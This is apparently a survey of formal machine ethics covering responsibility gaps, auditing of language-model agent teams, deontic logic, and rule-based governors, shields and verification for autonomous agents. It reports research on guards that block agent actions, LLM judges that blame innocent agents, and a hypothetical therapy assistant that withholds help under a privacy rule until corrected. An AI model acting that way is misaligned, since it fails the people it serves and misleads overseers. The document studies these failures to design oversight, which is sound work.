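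In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both the state's clemency board and its governor agree:

| | Governor refuses | Governor grants |
|---|---|---|
| Board refuses | executed | executed |
| Board supports | executed | lives |

Suppose both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. Neither could have guaranteed his survival, since the other could still have refused, so neither is counterfactually responsible. This is a responsibility gap, a bad joint outcome for which no individual agent counts as responsible.

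Logics of "seeing to it that" (STIT logics) lead to the opposite conclusion. In these logics, an agent is responsible if the action it took guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did. Each refusal guaranteed the execution, so both the board and the governor are responsible.

Under this definition, the gap appears in other cases instead. Suppose the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it, and both do. Each factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are counterfactually responsible, but neither factory's pollution alone guaranteed the deaths.

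| | Counterfactually responsible | Saw to it |
|---|---|---|
| Board and governor both refuse | nobody | both |
| Both factories pollute | both | nobody |
| All hundred fishermen overfish | nobody | nobody |

No individual fisherman is responsible under either definition, because none of them alone could have saved the fish or ensured their death.

Jiang and Naumov use "diffusion" for cases like the two factories, where more than one agent is responsible. Each agent can then blame the others, and bystanders can leave it to someone else to act, so having more people to hold to account is not necessarily better.

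Counterfactual responsibility also ignores what each agent was supposed to do. Jiang and Naumov describe a driver who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. The driver could have avoided the collision by driving on, whereas the lorry driver could no longer prevent it. Under the counterfactual definition, only the driver who was trying to obey the law is responsible. A model that included the lorry driver's earlier choice of how closely to follow could give a different result.

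### Deciding in order

Designers can sometimes close a responsibility gap by making agents act in turn, so that later agents know what earlier ones did. Give-way signs and priority rules do this for drivers at a junction.

In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose independently and all pick different colours, the team is disqualified and nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, which removes the responsibility gap but makes both men responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

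Changing the order of decisions doesn't remove the diffusion of responsibility in the clemency case. In practice the board decides first. If it refuses, it is not counterfactually responsible, because the governor might have refused anyway. The governor is not responsible either, because the governor can no longer save the prisoner. Ordering also cannot remove diffusion that exists when agents act simultaneously, since each agent keeps the action that would have prevented the outcome.

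A dictator who makes the whole decision leaves no gap and no diffusion. Other arrangements can achieve this too, but Jiang and Naumov prove that they are hard to recognise. They consider agents who each act once in a fixed order, with a logical formula that states which combinations of actions are acceptable. To check for gaps, a program must determine whether, for every unacceptable combination, there is an agent who could have guaranteed an acceptable one for all later choices by the others. This problem is complete for the class Π₃, which means it is as hard as any problem with the same three layers of "for every", "there is" and "for all". Checking for diffusion is complete for Π₂, which has only the first two layers. An efficient general method for either would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

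Checking for both properties at once is only Π₂-complete, so it is easier in this sense than checking for gaps alone. These results concern the worst case. A program can check a small table directly, but the table for twenty agents with two options each has over a million cells.

### Responsibility for the gap

When nobody is responsible for an outcome, someone may still be responsible for the fact that nobody is. For example, a conference reviewer who fails to review an assigned paper is responsible for the missing review. But if the committee's chair never assigned a reviewer, nobody is directly responsible for the missing review, and the chair is responsible for leaving it without a responsible person.

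*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines this idea for any number of levels. An agent has second-order responsibility if it could have prevented the first-order gap, whatever later agents did. Third-order responsibility concerns the gap that remains, and so on. In the clemency case, a board that refuses has second-order responsibility for the execution, because if it had supported the petition, a governor who refused would have been responsible.

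Suppose factories A, B and C decide in that order whether to dump 20 kg of pollutant into a river, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish.

| Who dumps | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| only C | C | first |
| B, with or without C, but not A | B | second |
| A, whatever the others do | A | third |

Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once and some combination of their actions would have avoided the bad outcome, no responsibility gap remains at order n. The problem of deciding whether responsibility up to order d closes the gap is complete for the class of questions with 2d + 1 layers.

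The main alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome. If A holds back and the other two dump, that group is B and C, who can then blame each other, whereas second-order responsibility falls on B alone. But if all three dump, only A is responsible at any order, although B and C did the same thing. The theorem guarantees that someone is always responsible, but who that is can depend entirely on who moved first.

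### When outcomes depend on chance

Few agents in the real world can guarantee an outcome, so *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) measures how much each agent's strategy raised the probability of a bad outcome and divides the total among the agents using the Shapley value.

In Mu and Najib's example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The cars crash only if neither stops. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib keep that group's actual strategy fixed and assume the other cars act in whatever way makes a crash least likely.

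| Cars that keep to not braking | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| first car only | 0.6 |
| second car only | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

The first car adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 to the chance of a crash if we count it first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if we count it second, so its degree of responsibility is the average, 0.64. By the same method, the second car's degree is 0.24. The two degrees sum to 0.88, which excludes the 0.12 chance of a crash that nobody could have avoided. If both cars brake and crash anyway, both degrees are 0.

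The first car has more responsibility because it was better able to stop. If the second car had perfect brakes, its degree of responsibility would rise from 0.24 to 0.6. This measure is reasonable for judging the choice not to brake, but a manufacturer could reduce its car's responsibility by fitting worse brakes, unless the model includes the choice of brakes.

Mu and Najib also use the measure for planning. Their agents weigh expected rewards, such as a shorter journey, against the responsibility they would incur. The method looks for combinations of strategies in which no agent would want to change only its own strategy. They also add the measure to a logic for probabilistic games and prove that a program can check the logic's formulas in polynomial space, although this may take exponential time.

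### Teams of language-model agents

All these methods assume that we know who did what. Software agents built on language models often work in teams and pass tasks to one another, and their logs may not record enough to reconstruct this. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B. B uses a third-party add-on, which calls an external service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call to the service, but not that A started the task or that the system selected the add-on at runtime, so an auditor would see only B, the last agent involved.

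Nian and colleagues propose measuring the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain. They argue that an agent system can be accountable only if its records make such an audit possible. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing it to a tamper-evident log added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine such records with the Chockler-Halpern measure. In their system, each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. After a failure, the program discards any message whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and calculates

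    ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where X is the set of messages in the cause and W is the set of facts held fixed. If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, X contains both and W is empty, so each has a degree of 1/2. The program reruns the incident without the supposed cause to check the result. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent also broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance. A rule of this kind would clear the driver who braked at the yellow light.

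Du and Chen tested this on a team of a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers and a verifier. The team solved school mathematics problems, and Du and Chen deliberately introduced faults. In 138 of the 145 resulting failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, because the aggregator would have prevented the wrong answer if it had fulfilled one of its duties. The error in the table is the total difference between the reported and the correct degrees of responsibility.

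| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.589 |
| Testing one change at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita | 0.159 |

This comparison favours Audita, because Du and Chen defined the correct answers using the same duties and measure of responsibility that Audita uses. A judge that names one culprit can't score well when the correct answer includes two. With the smallest model they tested, the Shapley value had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

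The results for accidents without a culprit depend less on how one grades responsibility. Du and Chen used 42 public accident reports to simulate robot incidents, including 300 in which nobody was at fault. Audita assigned no blame in any of the 300. The language-model judges named a culprit every time, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another test, a worker was hurt because a supervising agent never sent the order to halt. The judges named an innocent agent as the culprit in 67 to 100 per cent of runs unless the prompt listed the supervising agent as a candidate. The main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

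Audita's verdicts depend heavily on the duties that people register. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. The time needed to search for causes also roughly doubles with each additional candidate message, reaching one second at around eight candidates.

The method also requires incidents that can be rerun. On a benchmark of 184 fixed logs, which can't be rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 41 to 51 per cent for the judges.

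## Reasoning with duties that conflict

Du and Chen's auditing system looks for a duty that an agent broke, but sometimes an agent can't avoid breaking one. Someone who has promised to meet a friend at noon may pass a drowning stranger on the way and not have time to both save the stranger and keep the promise. This conflict arises within a single set of rules, unlike a disagreement between ethical theories, and an agent that reasons from those rules needs a logic that can handle it.

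### Two contradictions in standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The standard version adds an operator O to classical logic, so that O p means "it ought to be the case that p". It has three principles:

- if p is a logical truth, or the circumstances make it certain, then O p;
- if O(p → q) and O p, then O q;
- O p and O ¬p are never both true.

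Let m stand for meeting the friend and r for rescuing the stranger. The logic then yields a contradiction in a few lines:

    1. O m            (the promise)
    2. O r            (the stranger is drowning)
    3. O(r → ¬m)      (there is no time for both)
    4. O ¬m           (from 2 and 3)
    5. contradiction  (1 and 4)

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so a machine using it could derive that any action is both obligatory and forbidden. Dropping the third principle doesn't help, because O m and O ¬m together still imply O q for any q, so the person who made the promise would have a duty to do anything, including rob a bank.

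The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a subtler case in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. These four statements are consistent in English, and none follows from the others. With g for going and t for telling, they become:

    1. O g
    2. O(g → t)
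    3. ¬g → O ¬t
    4. ¬g
    5. O t            (from 1 and 2)
    6. O ¬t           (from 3 and 4)

The trouble comes from line 3, a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when someone breaks another duty. We could avoid the contradiction by rewriting line 2 as g → O t, but the new line would follow from line 4 alone, because in classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. For the same reason, "if he goes, he ought to burn their house down" would also follow. If we instead rewrite line 3 as O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1, but so does O(¬g → t), so the new line 3 gives him no guidance if he stays at home.

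### Lying to a murderer

Defeasible rules, which hold by default but give way to stronger ones, are the usual remedy for conflicts like the one between the promise and the rescue. Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, wrote such rules as answer set programs to compare three views of lying. Kant held that you must tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, when the truth will lead to the friend's death. Benjamin Constant replied that you owe the truth only to people who deserve it.

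Ganascia's first program follows Aristotle in choosing the least unjust action, which it finds with the principle of the least bad consequence. If the programmer enters only that lying and murder are both bad, the answer sets split evenly between lying and telling the truth. If the programmer adds that a lie is better than a murder, only the answer sets with the lie remain. Ganascia points out that the program has no general principle to justify this preference, so someone has to enter it.

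The Kantian program has no preferences. Like Olson's logic, it universalises the agent's rule, but its test is whether at least one person remains trustworthy. If everyone may lie, nobody remains trustworthy, so the agent has to tell the truth and betray the friend.

Constant's view needs a rule with an exception. In simplified notation:

    tell(truth) ← not undeserving.
    tell(lie) ← undeserving.
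    undeserving ← worst(truth,C), worse(C,lie).

The agent tells the truth by default, but an asker does not deserve the truth if the worst consequence of telling it is worse than a lie. All the answer sets now contain the lie, and Ganascia notes that nobody had to state that lying is better than denouncing a friend.

The program still relies on a comparison. In the Aristotelian version, murder and lying each count as worse than anything they are not explicitly better than. If Constant's program keeps these two rules, it can derive both that the murder is worse than the lie and that the lie is worse than the murder. It favours the lie because its third rule checks only whether the murder is worse. The programmer therefore still chooses the ranking, but that choice is harder to see.

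### Reasons as default rules

The philosopher John Horty made the ranking an explicit part of the logic. His theory concerns reasons in the everyday sense, such as the new chef and excellent reviews someone might mention to persuade a friend to eat at a restaurant (Nair and Horty 2014, *The Logic of Reasons*). In the theory, a fact is a reason for an action if a default rule leads from the fact to the action. For example, the fact that the stranger is drowning is a reason for a rescue because of the rule "drowning → rescue".

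Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, summarise the formal version. A theory ⟨W, D, <⟩ consists of facts W, default rules D and a priority order <. A scenario S is a set of rules that the agent might accept. Relative to S, a rule is:

- triggered if W and the conclusions of S imply its premise;
- conflicted if W and the conclusions of S imply the opposite of its conclusion;
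- defeated if some triggered rule has higher priority and a conclusion that, given W, excludes its own.

A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. The agent's obligations are the conclusions of a proper scenario.

In the promise and rescue example, the facts are that the agent made a promise, a stranger is drowning, and there is no time for both. The rules are "promised → meet" and "drowning → rescue", and there are four scenarios to check.

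| Rules the agent accepts | Binding rules without a ranking | Binding rules if rescue ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| neither | both | rescue |
| promise | promise | neither |
| rescue | rescue | rescue |
| both | neither | neither |

A scenario is proper under a ranking when its entry in the first column matches its entry in the column for that ranking. If rescue ranks higher, only the third row matches, so the agent ought to rescue the stranger. The promise rule stays in the theory and will bind again when nobody is drowning.

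Without a ranking, the second and third rows both match. Horty offers two readings of this result. On the conflict account, the agent has both obligations, but the logic does not combine them into an obligation to do the impossible. On the disjunctive account, the agent ought to do one or the other. Baum and colleagues swap these two definitions, but the agent they describe follows the disjunctive account and chooses a proper scenario at random.

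The definition of defeat compares rules one at a time, so ten minor reasons together can never defeat one that ranks above each of them. People don't usually weigh reasons this way. Nair and Horty discuss this problem, which they call reason accrual. They also discuss undercutting, where a fact removes a reason's force instead of outweighing it. For example, the fact that a promise was made at gunpoint plausibly removes its force as a reason.

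### Broken duties and overridden ones

Horty's definitions also remove the contradiction from Chisholm's case. Since the man does not go, the rule that he should go is conflicted, the rule about telling the neighbours if he goes is not triggered, and only the fallback rule binds. But his duty to go has disappeared, just as the promise did when the rescue defeated it. The two cases should be treated differently, because the rescuer has an excuse for missing the meeting and the man who stayed at home has none. Taken literally, the definition of "ought" in Baum and colleagues' paper implies that he ought not to go, since it covers everything that follows from the facts, including the fact that he does not go. Their agent avoids this by acting only on the conclusions of rules.

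*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) uses weak constraints, another feature of answer set programming. The solver may violate a weak constraint, but doing so adds a penalty, and it looks for the answer sets with the lowest total penalty. Suppose not going, going without telling, and telling without going each carry a penalty of 1. If the man does not go, the total penalty is 2 if he tells the neighbours and 1 if he keeps quiet. The program therefore recommends keeping quiet, and the remaining penalty of 1 records that he broke a duty.

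### Where the priorities come from

None of these logics determines that a rescue matters more than a promise. Most simply, a designer can fix the ranking in advance. Horty also allows variable priorities, where further default rules set the ranking according to the circumstances. For example, a rule could rank the promise higher if the agent promised to deliver urgent medicine and other people are already helping the swimmer. Someone then has to write those rules and rank them when they conflict. Constant preferred the most specific principle that fits the situation, but this doesn't settle a conflict between "keep promises" and "rescue the drowning", since neither is a special case of the other.

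Baum and colleagues let the agent learn its ranking from objections. A "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, names the obligation the agent should have fulfilled and the reason for it. Suppose the agent has both rules but no ranking, picks the promise at random and walks past the stranger. The judge replies that the agent should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent adds the rule "drowning → rescue" if it lacks it, and ranks that rule above every rule in the scenario it acted on.

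This procedure may rank rules that the judge never mentioned. If the agent was also following an unrelated rule, such as staying off private land, rescue now outranks that rule too. Two judges who disagree could also teach the agent that each of two rules outranks the other, which makes the order meaningless. Baum and colleagues leave the problem of inconsistent feedback to future research.

### A supervisor for a learning agent

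Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori proposed the normative supervisor in 2021 to make such an agent follow norms. It represents the norms and the agent's current situation in defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover called SPINdle checks which of the available actions comply. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, classes the supervisor as a shield, a filter that keeps an agent from taking unsafe actions.

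The early tests used the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player earns extra points for eating frightened ghosts. "Vegan" Pac-Man must not eat any ghosts, and "vegetarian" Pac-Man must not eat the blue one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gave Pac-Man a more abstract duty to be benevolent, which further rules had to define step by step, starting with the rule that eating a person is not benevolent. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* compared the original supervisor with one based on weak constraints, using an agent trained on 250 games and tested on 1,000. The vegan rules also forbade Pac-Man from stopping where a ghost could run into him, but he could still end up eating one, because checking each move for compliance does not guarantee that the agent will always have a compliant move left.

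A filter can also leave an agent stuck, as Dargasz showed in a simulation where a robot delivered packages across a river. The river had two bridges, and a person who never moved blocked the one on the shorter route. A robot trained without the filter learned to take this route. When the filter was then switched on, the robot kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and completed none of 1,000 deliveries. A robot trained with the filter learned to use the other bridge and completed all 1,000.

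Research on norms for learning agents has continued, for example with the pipeline in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026). Baum and colleagues object to the supervisor mainly because someone has to write its complete set of rules in advance, whereas their agent builds up its rules from feedback.

### One decision in GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend the idea to agents of almost any design, including language models. GRACE stands for "Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt". It divides the work among three modules:

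- The moral module applies Horty-style rules to the situation and returns the types of action that are permissible, such as "protect this information".
- The decision-making module contains the original agent, which chooses a specific action that serves its goal and fits one of the permissible types.
- The guard checks the chosen action and blocks it if it fits none of them.

A "moral advisor" outside the system, such as a user or an expert committee, can object to what the agent does.

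A hypothetical therapy assistant built on a language model starts with two rules, "private information → protect it" and "explicit wish → follow it", and the second ranks higher. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module classifies the patient's location as private and finds no explicit wish, so it permits only one type of action, protecting the location. The assistant can't alert anyone effectively without revealing where the patient is, so the decision-making module does nothing. The guard confirms that doing nothing reveals no private information and allows it.

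The advisor then objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module first identifies the module at fault. Reporting was not among the permissible action types it had passed on, so its own rules were at fault. It adds the rule "foreseeable harm → report it" and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only rule the message had triggered. If reporting had been on the list as the required action, the other two modules would have been at fault and the rules would have stayed the same.

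Later the patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply. Reporting defeats privacy, but the advisor has never ranked reporting against the patient's wishes, so the moral module permits following either rule. The decision-making module might estimate the danger and decide to call. The guard would then block the call if the number did not belong to an emergency service.

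The moral module can explain why reporting outranks privacy, but it leaves the choice between intervening and standing by to the language model, whose reasoning is opaque. Jahn and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the model can judge risks that the rules can't express. But they built GRACE to avoid leaving moral choices to an opaque system, and in this example the language model makes the most serious one. A further objection from the advisor could settle whether intervening outranks standing by, but only after the assistant had chosen wrongly at least once.

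Oddly, the definition of defeat also means that the reporting rule defeats the privacy rule even if the assistant decides not to report. If the assistant follows the patient's wish and does not intervene, the rules no longer require it to keep the location private, although it could easily do both.

### What the implementations showed

Dargasz built the reinforcement learning version and tested it in the river simulation. The robot has to deliver its package across a narrow bridge, where it can push people off by walking into them. Others may fall into the water from the shore. One neural network learned to make deliveries, another to rescue people, and a third to predict which moves would push someone off. A program with fixed rules acted as the judge and taught the robot two duties, to rescue people and not to push them, with rescue ranked higher.

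After 100 episodes of feedback, the robot had learned the two rules and the ranking. Dargasz then tested it on 1,000 episodes and compared it with an agent trained on a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and pushes.

| | Agent with reasons | Agent with combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
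| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent with reasons found its duties in conflict 44 times, and these were exactly the episodes in which it pushed someone, so it did what the judge had taught it. The other agent got better results because it had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time.

The 44 conflicts result partly from how the program defines a conflict. The rescue network outputs a single next move, and the program treats every other move as a breach of the duty to rescue. If the chosen move would push someone, the duties conflict under this definition, even when a slightly slower rescue would satisfy both. A better definition would be that duties conflict only when no complete course of action fulfils both, but applying it takes more computation and requires knowing how long a person can stay afloat.

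Dargasz argues that the ranking was reasonable because the judge did not know how long people could stay afloat or how likely a collision was to push someone in. The reward-trained agent learned the timing over thousands of practice episodes, and such practice would be unacceptable with real people. It also learned to wait where one person always fell in. It therefore encountered more emergencies than the other agent, which had often finished its delivery before the fall. Such habits might fail in a simulation with different timing.

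Learning the right reasons did not always produce the behaviour the judge expected. The judge wanted the robot to stay off an occupied bridge, but the network had learned only not to push anyone, so the robot still walked onto the bridge behind people. The rescue network received its reward only once nobody was left in the water, so after pushing someone in on the way to a rescue, the robot saved that person first because they were closer.

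For language models, Jahn and colleagues cite a software release from January 2026 as a proof of concept but report no measurements, so there is no evidence yet of how often the moral module misreads a message or the guard lets a bad action through. They are developing a full implementation and plan to measure how much performance the agent loses, how reliably it follows its norms in new situations, and how well it learns from real human overseers. In Dargasz's experiments, the simulation signalled to the robot when someone was drowning or standing on the bridge, and the judge never contradicted itself.

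## Connecting ethical reasoning to an agent and verifying it

GRACE and the normative supervisor both keep the ethical rules in a separate component that limits what the rest of the agent may do. Dennis calls such designs constraint-based because they assume that only some of a system's reasoning involves ethics, whereas a global design treats every decision as an ethical one. Constraint-based designs differ mainly in when the ethical component acts and what it does if every option is bad.

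### Where the ethical component acts

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for unmanned military aircraft. It evaluates a plan just before the aircraft carries it out and prohibits it if it is unethical. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues connect this design with Matteo Turilli's argument that a machine's rules have to block forbidden actions beforehand. People can break a rule and risk punishment, but the threat of punishment has no effect on a machine.

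Blocking works when doing nothing is safe, as it usually is for an armed drone that can hold its fire, but it doesn't help an aircraft that is running out of fuel and has no harmless place to land. A governor must also recognise what to block. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, use proportionate means and avoid unnecessary suffering. In 2018, ETHICAA considered it difficult or even impossible for a machine to apply these general principles to a real situation.

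Before every move, Alan Winfield's consequence engine simulates each move available to the robot and scores the result for everyone involved, for example 0 for being safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the rule for choosing among these moves. If people are equally safe whatever the robot does, it makes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it makes the move with the least bad result for the people. The robot may therefore bump into someone, which it normally avoids, to keep them from falling into a hole.

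Winfield's team tested this with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One e-puck had to reach a target, while others played humans and drove towards a hole. When there was one "human", the robot always diverted it. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Noise and the starting conditions affected the results, but the team also saw the robot dither. It chose again at each step, so it could start towards one "human", turn to the other and reach neither in time.

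A third design uses a BDI agent, which a programmer writes in terms of beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (adopted plans). In the 2013 aircraft paper, Dennis and colleagues added ethics to a BDI language and called the result Ethan. The aircraft's ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, and the designers assume these plans are ethical. The agent requests new plans from a route planner only when no ordinary plan is available or the available ones have failed. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate.

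In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Each concern has a rank, and a higher number means a more serious violation.

| Plan | Concerns it may violate | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | damaging the aircraft; hitting runway lights | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | damaging the aircraft; hitting a person | 1, 3 |
| Continue | hitting a manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent first compares the most serious violations of each option, and considers the number of violations only if those are equally serious. It therefore turns left, although continuing would violate fewer concerns. The ranking ignores probability and the extent of the damage, so if the planner reports a one-in-a-million risk to a person, the agent will prefer the certain loss of the aircraft.

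| Design | When it acts | If every option is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Arkin's governor | before a chosen plan runs | it allows none |
| Consequence engine | before every move | it keeps the moves that are least harmful to people |
| Ethan | when ordinary plans run out | it picks the plan with the least serious violations |

These designs date from before 2015, and later ones combined them. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield connected a BDI governor to a real robot. Their governor could request its own alternatives, such as points where the robot could intercept a person walking towards danger. A 2021 design by Cardoso and others has separate reasoners for safety, privacy, dignity and politeness, which send their results to an arbiter.

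### Judging another agent

An agent that can assess its own options can use the same method to assess someone else's. Cointe and colleagues published a judgement process for both purposes in 2016. The agent first works out its beliefs and desires. It then determines which actions are possible, which would satisfy a desire, and which its moral rules and values support. Finally, it applies a ranked list of ethical principles to these sets of actions.

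Constant's case of the murderer at the door illustrates the process. In this version, the murderer also threatens the person hiding the friend. The agent has three principles, which the table lists from most to least important.

| | Double effect | Avoid whatever a moral rule forbids | Do whatever a desire or moral rule supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | passes | fails | passes |
| Lie | fails | fails | passes |
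| Refuse to answer | passes | passes | passes |

Telling the truth and refusing both pass the most important principle. The second principle breaks the tie, so the agent refuses to answer.

The agent can judge someone else by replacing parts of its own knowledge with the other's. In the test program, Robin Hood believes that Paul is the only poor person. Robin would like to court Marian and steal from the rich, but he ranks moral actions above merely desired ones, so his own rightful action is to give to Paul. He then learns that Little John has given money to Peter, who Robin believes is rich.

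- In a blind judgement, Robin uses only his own beliefs and ethics, and finds Little John unethical.
- In a partly informed judgement, he can adopt Little John's beliefs. Little John thinks that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, so Robin now finds him ethical.
- In a fully informed judgement, Robin also adopts Little John's desires, moral rules and principles, and so reproduces his whole reasoning.

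A partly informed judge can instead adopt only the other agent's moral rules, for example to assess a doctor by the medical profession's code.

A fully informed judgement tests only whether agents follow their own ethics, so a thief whose principles permit theft would pass. The blind judgement is very strict, because the program calls Little John unethical unless he does exactly what Robin himself ought to do. Little John would therefore also fail if he waited. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no degrees of rightness and leave open how one agent learns another's beliefs. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier later built the process into BDI agents that trade financial assets according to the moral preferences of their stakeholders.

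### Checking every possible run

Judging assesses what an agent has done, whereas verification aims to establish in advance what it will do. Model checking is an exhaustive automated examination of a system's possible runs against a logical specification. Dennis gives the example of a robot with two rules: stop if you believe there is an obstacle, and follow a path if you believe there is one. Each belief may be present or absent, which makes four possible inputs. The checker runs the program on all four and tests a property such as

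    □(B obstacle → stop)

Here □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". The property concerns only what the robot believes and tries to do, so the robot can satisfy it and still hit an obstacle that its sensors missed.

Some checkers work on a simplified model of a program, which may differ from the program itself. The one used for Ethan avoids this risk by running the agent's actual program on a modified Java virtual machine, but it still needs a simulation of the agent's surroundings.

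Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, verified that an aircraft's agent executes the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis and Fisher describe one of the scenarios, an emergency landing with four possible sites. Landing in an empty field violates nothing in the policy. Landing on a public road or in a field with power lines risks damaging property, and landing in a field with people in it risks harming them. Harming people is the most serious violation in the policy, and damaging property is the least serious.

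The checker ran the agent with every combination of available sites. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. Four sites give 15 combinations with at least one site, and the aircraft should land among people in only one of them, where it has no other choice. In other checks, the researchers varied which concerns each plan violated, or whether a plan succeeded.

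The 2013 paper gives the formulas for another scenario, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on. The agent's ordinary plan is to turn right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. Three plans remain:

| Plan | Concerns it may violate | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | the rule to turn right | 2 |
| Return to base | hitting an aircraft | 4 |
| Emergency landing | the low-flying rule; hitting objects on the ground; hitting an aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |

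Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each concern. The last property is that if the chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft, so does every plan the agent has not yet tried. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

These four properties don't fully establish that the agent picks the best plan. After trying to turn left, it could choose the emergency landing over returning to base and still satisfy all four, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. But the landing violates two further concerns. Dennis and colleagues state that similar properties can prove that the agent picks the best plan.

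The result also depends on several assumptions. The planner must label each plan correctly, and in the 2013 prototype the programmers wrote the planner's answers for each scenario in advance. The designers must know every context, such as taxiing or landing, and the aircraft must be in only one at a time. If two contexts overlapped, the agent might have no way to compare concerns from one with concerns from the other.

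### Proofs about the consequence engine

Dennis and colleagues also rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine to verify it. The physical world has too many states to check, so they used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. Two humans each had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

Their version replaces the original robots' weighted sum with a strict order. It keeps only the moves that are best for humans, then chooses the safest of these for the robot. It still adds up harms to different people. With Winfield's scores, bumping into three people counts as 12 and letting one fall counts as 10, so the robot would let that person fall.

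The checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. The researchers instead proved the weaker property that a person does not fall if the robot has a safe path to them whenever it believes they are in danger. This held for both humans only because, in this layout, the robot's first move always took it to the same corner, so it never had to choose between two people it could reach.

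Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, object that this approach covers ethics only when an agent chooses between actions, and not rules about its behaviour in general. They also point out that complex systems with several agents have so many possible runs that model checking becomes difficult or impossible. They instead use a theorem prover, which derives a property from a description of the agent without trying every run. However, when a proof fails, the property may be false or the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists.

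Their example is a self-driving car with two moral rules. Caution requires it to stay below 30 km/h on ice, and respect for other drivers requires at least 80 km/h on a motorway. On an icy motorway it cannot do both. If caution comes first, we can turn the ranking into two consistent properties:

    ice → speed ≤ 30
    motorway ∧ ¬ice → speed ≥ 80

Bonnet and colleagues note that another ethical rule might reverse the ranking when the car is heading to a hospital emergency department. A prover could then certify that the car drives at 80 km/h on ice.

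### When the context changes

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built this kind of change into Juno, a 2021 system that embeds HERA in a BDI agent. Each context has a logical condition, such as "it is night", and an update that applies when the condition holds. The update can change utilities, add goals or change which outcomes count as harming someone. The ethical principle stays the same but can give a different verdict after the update.

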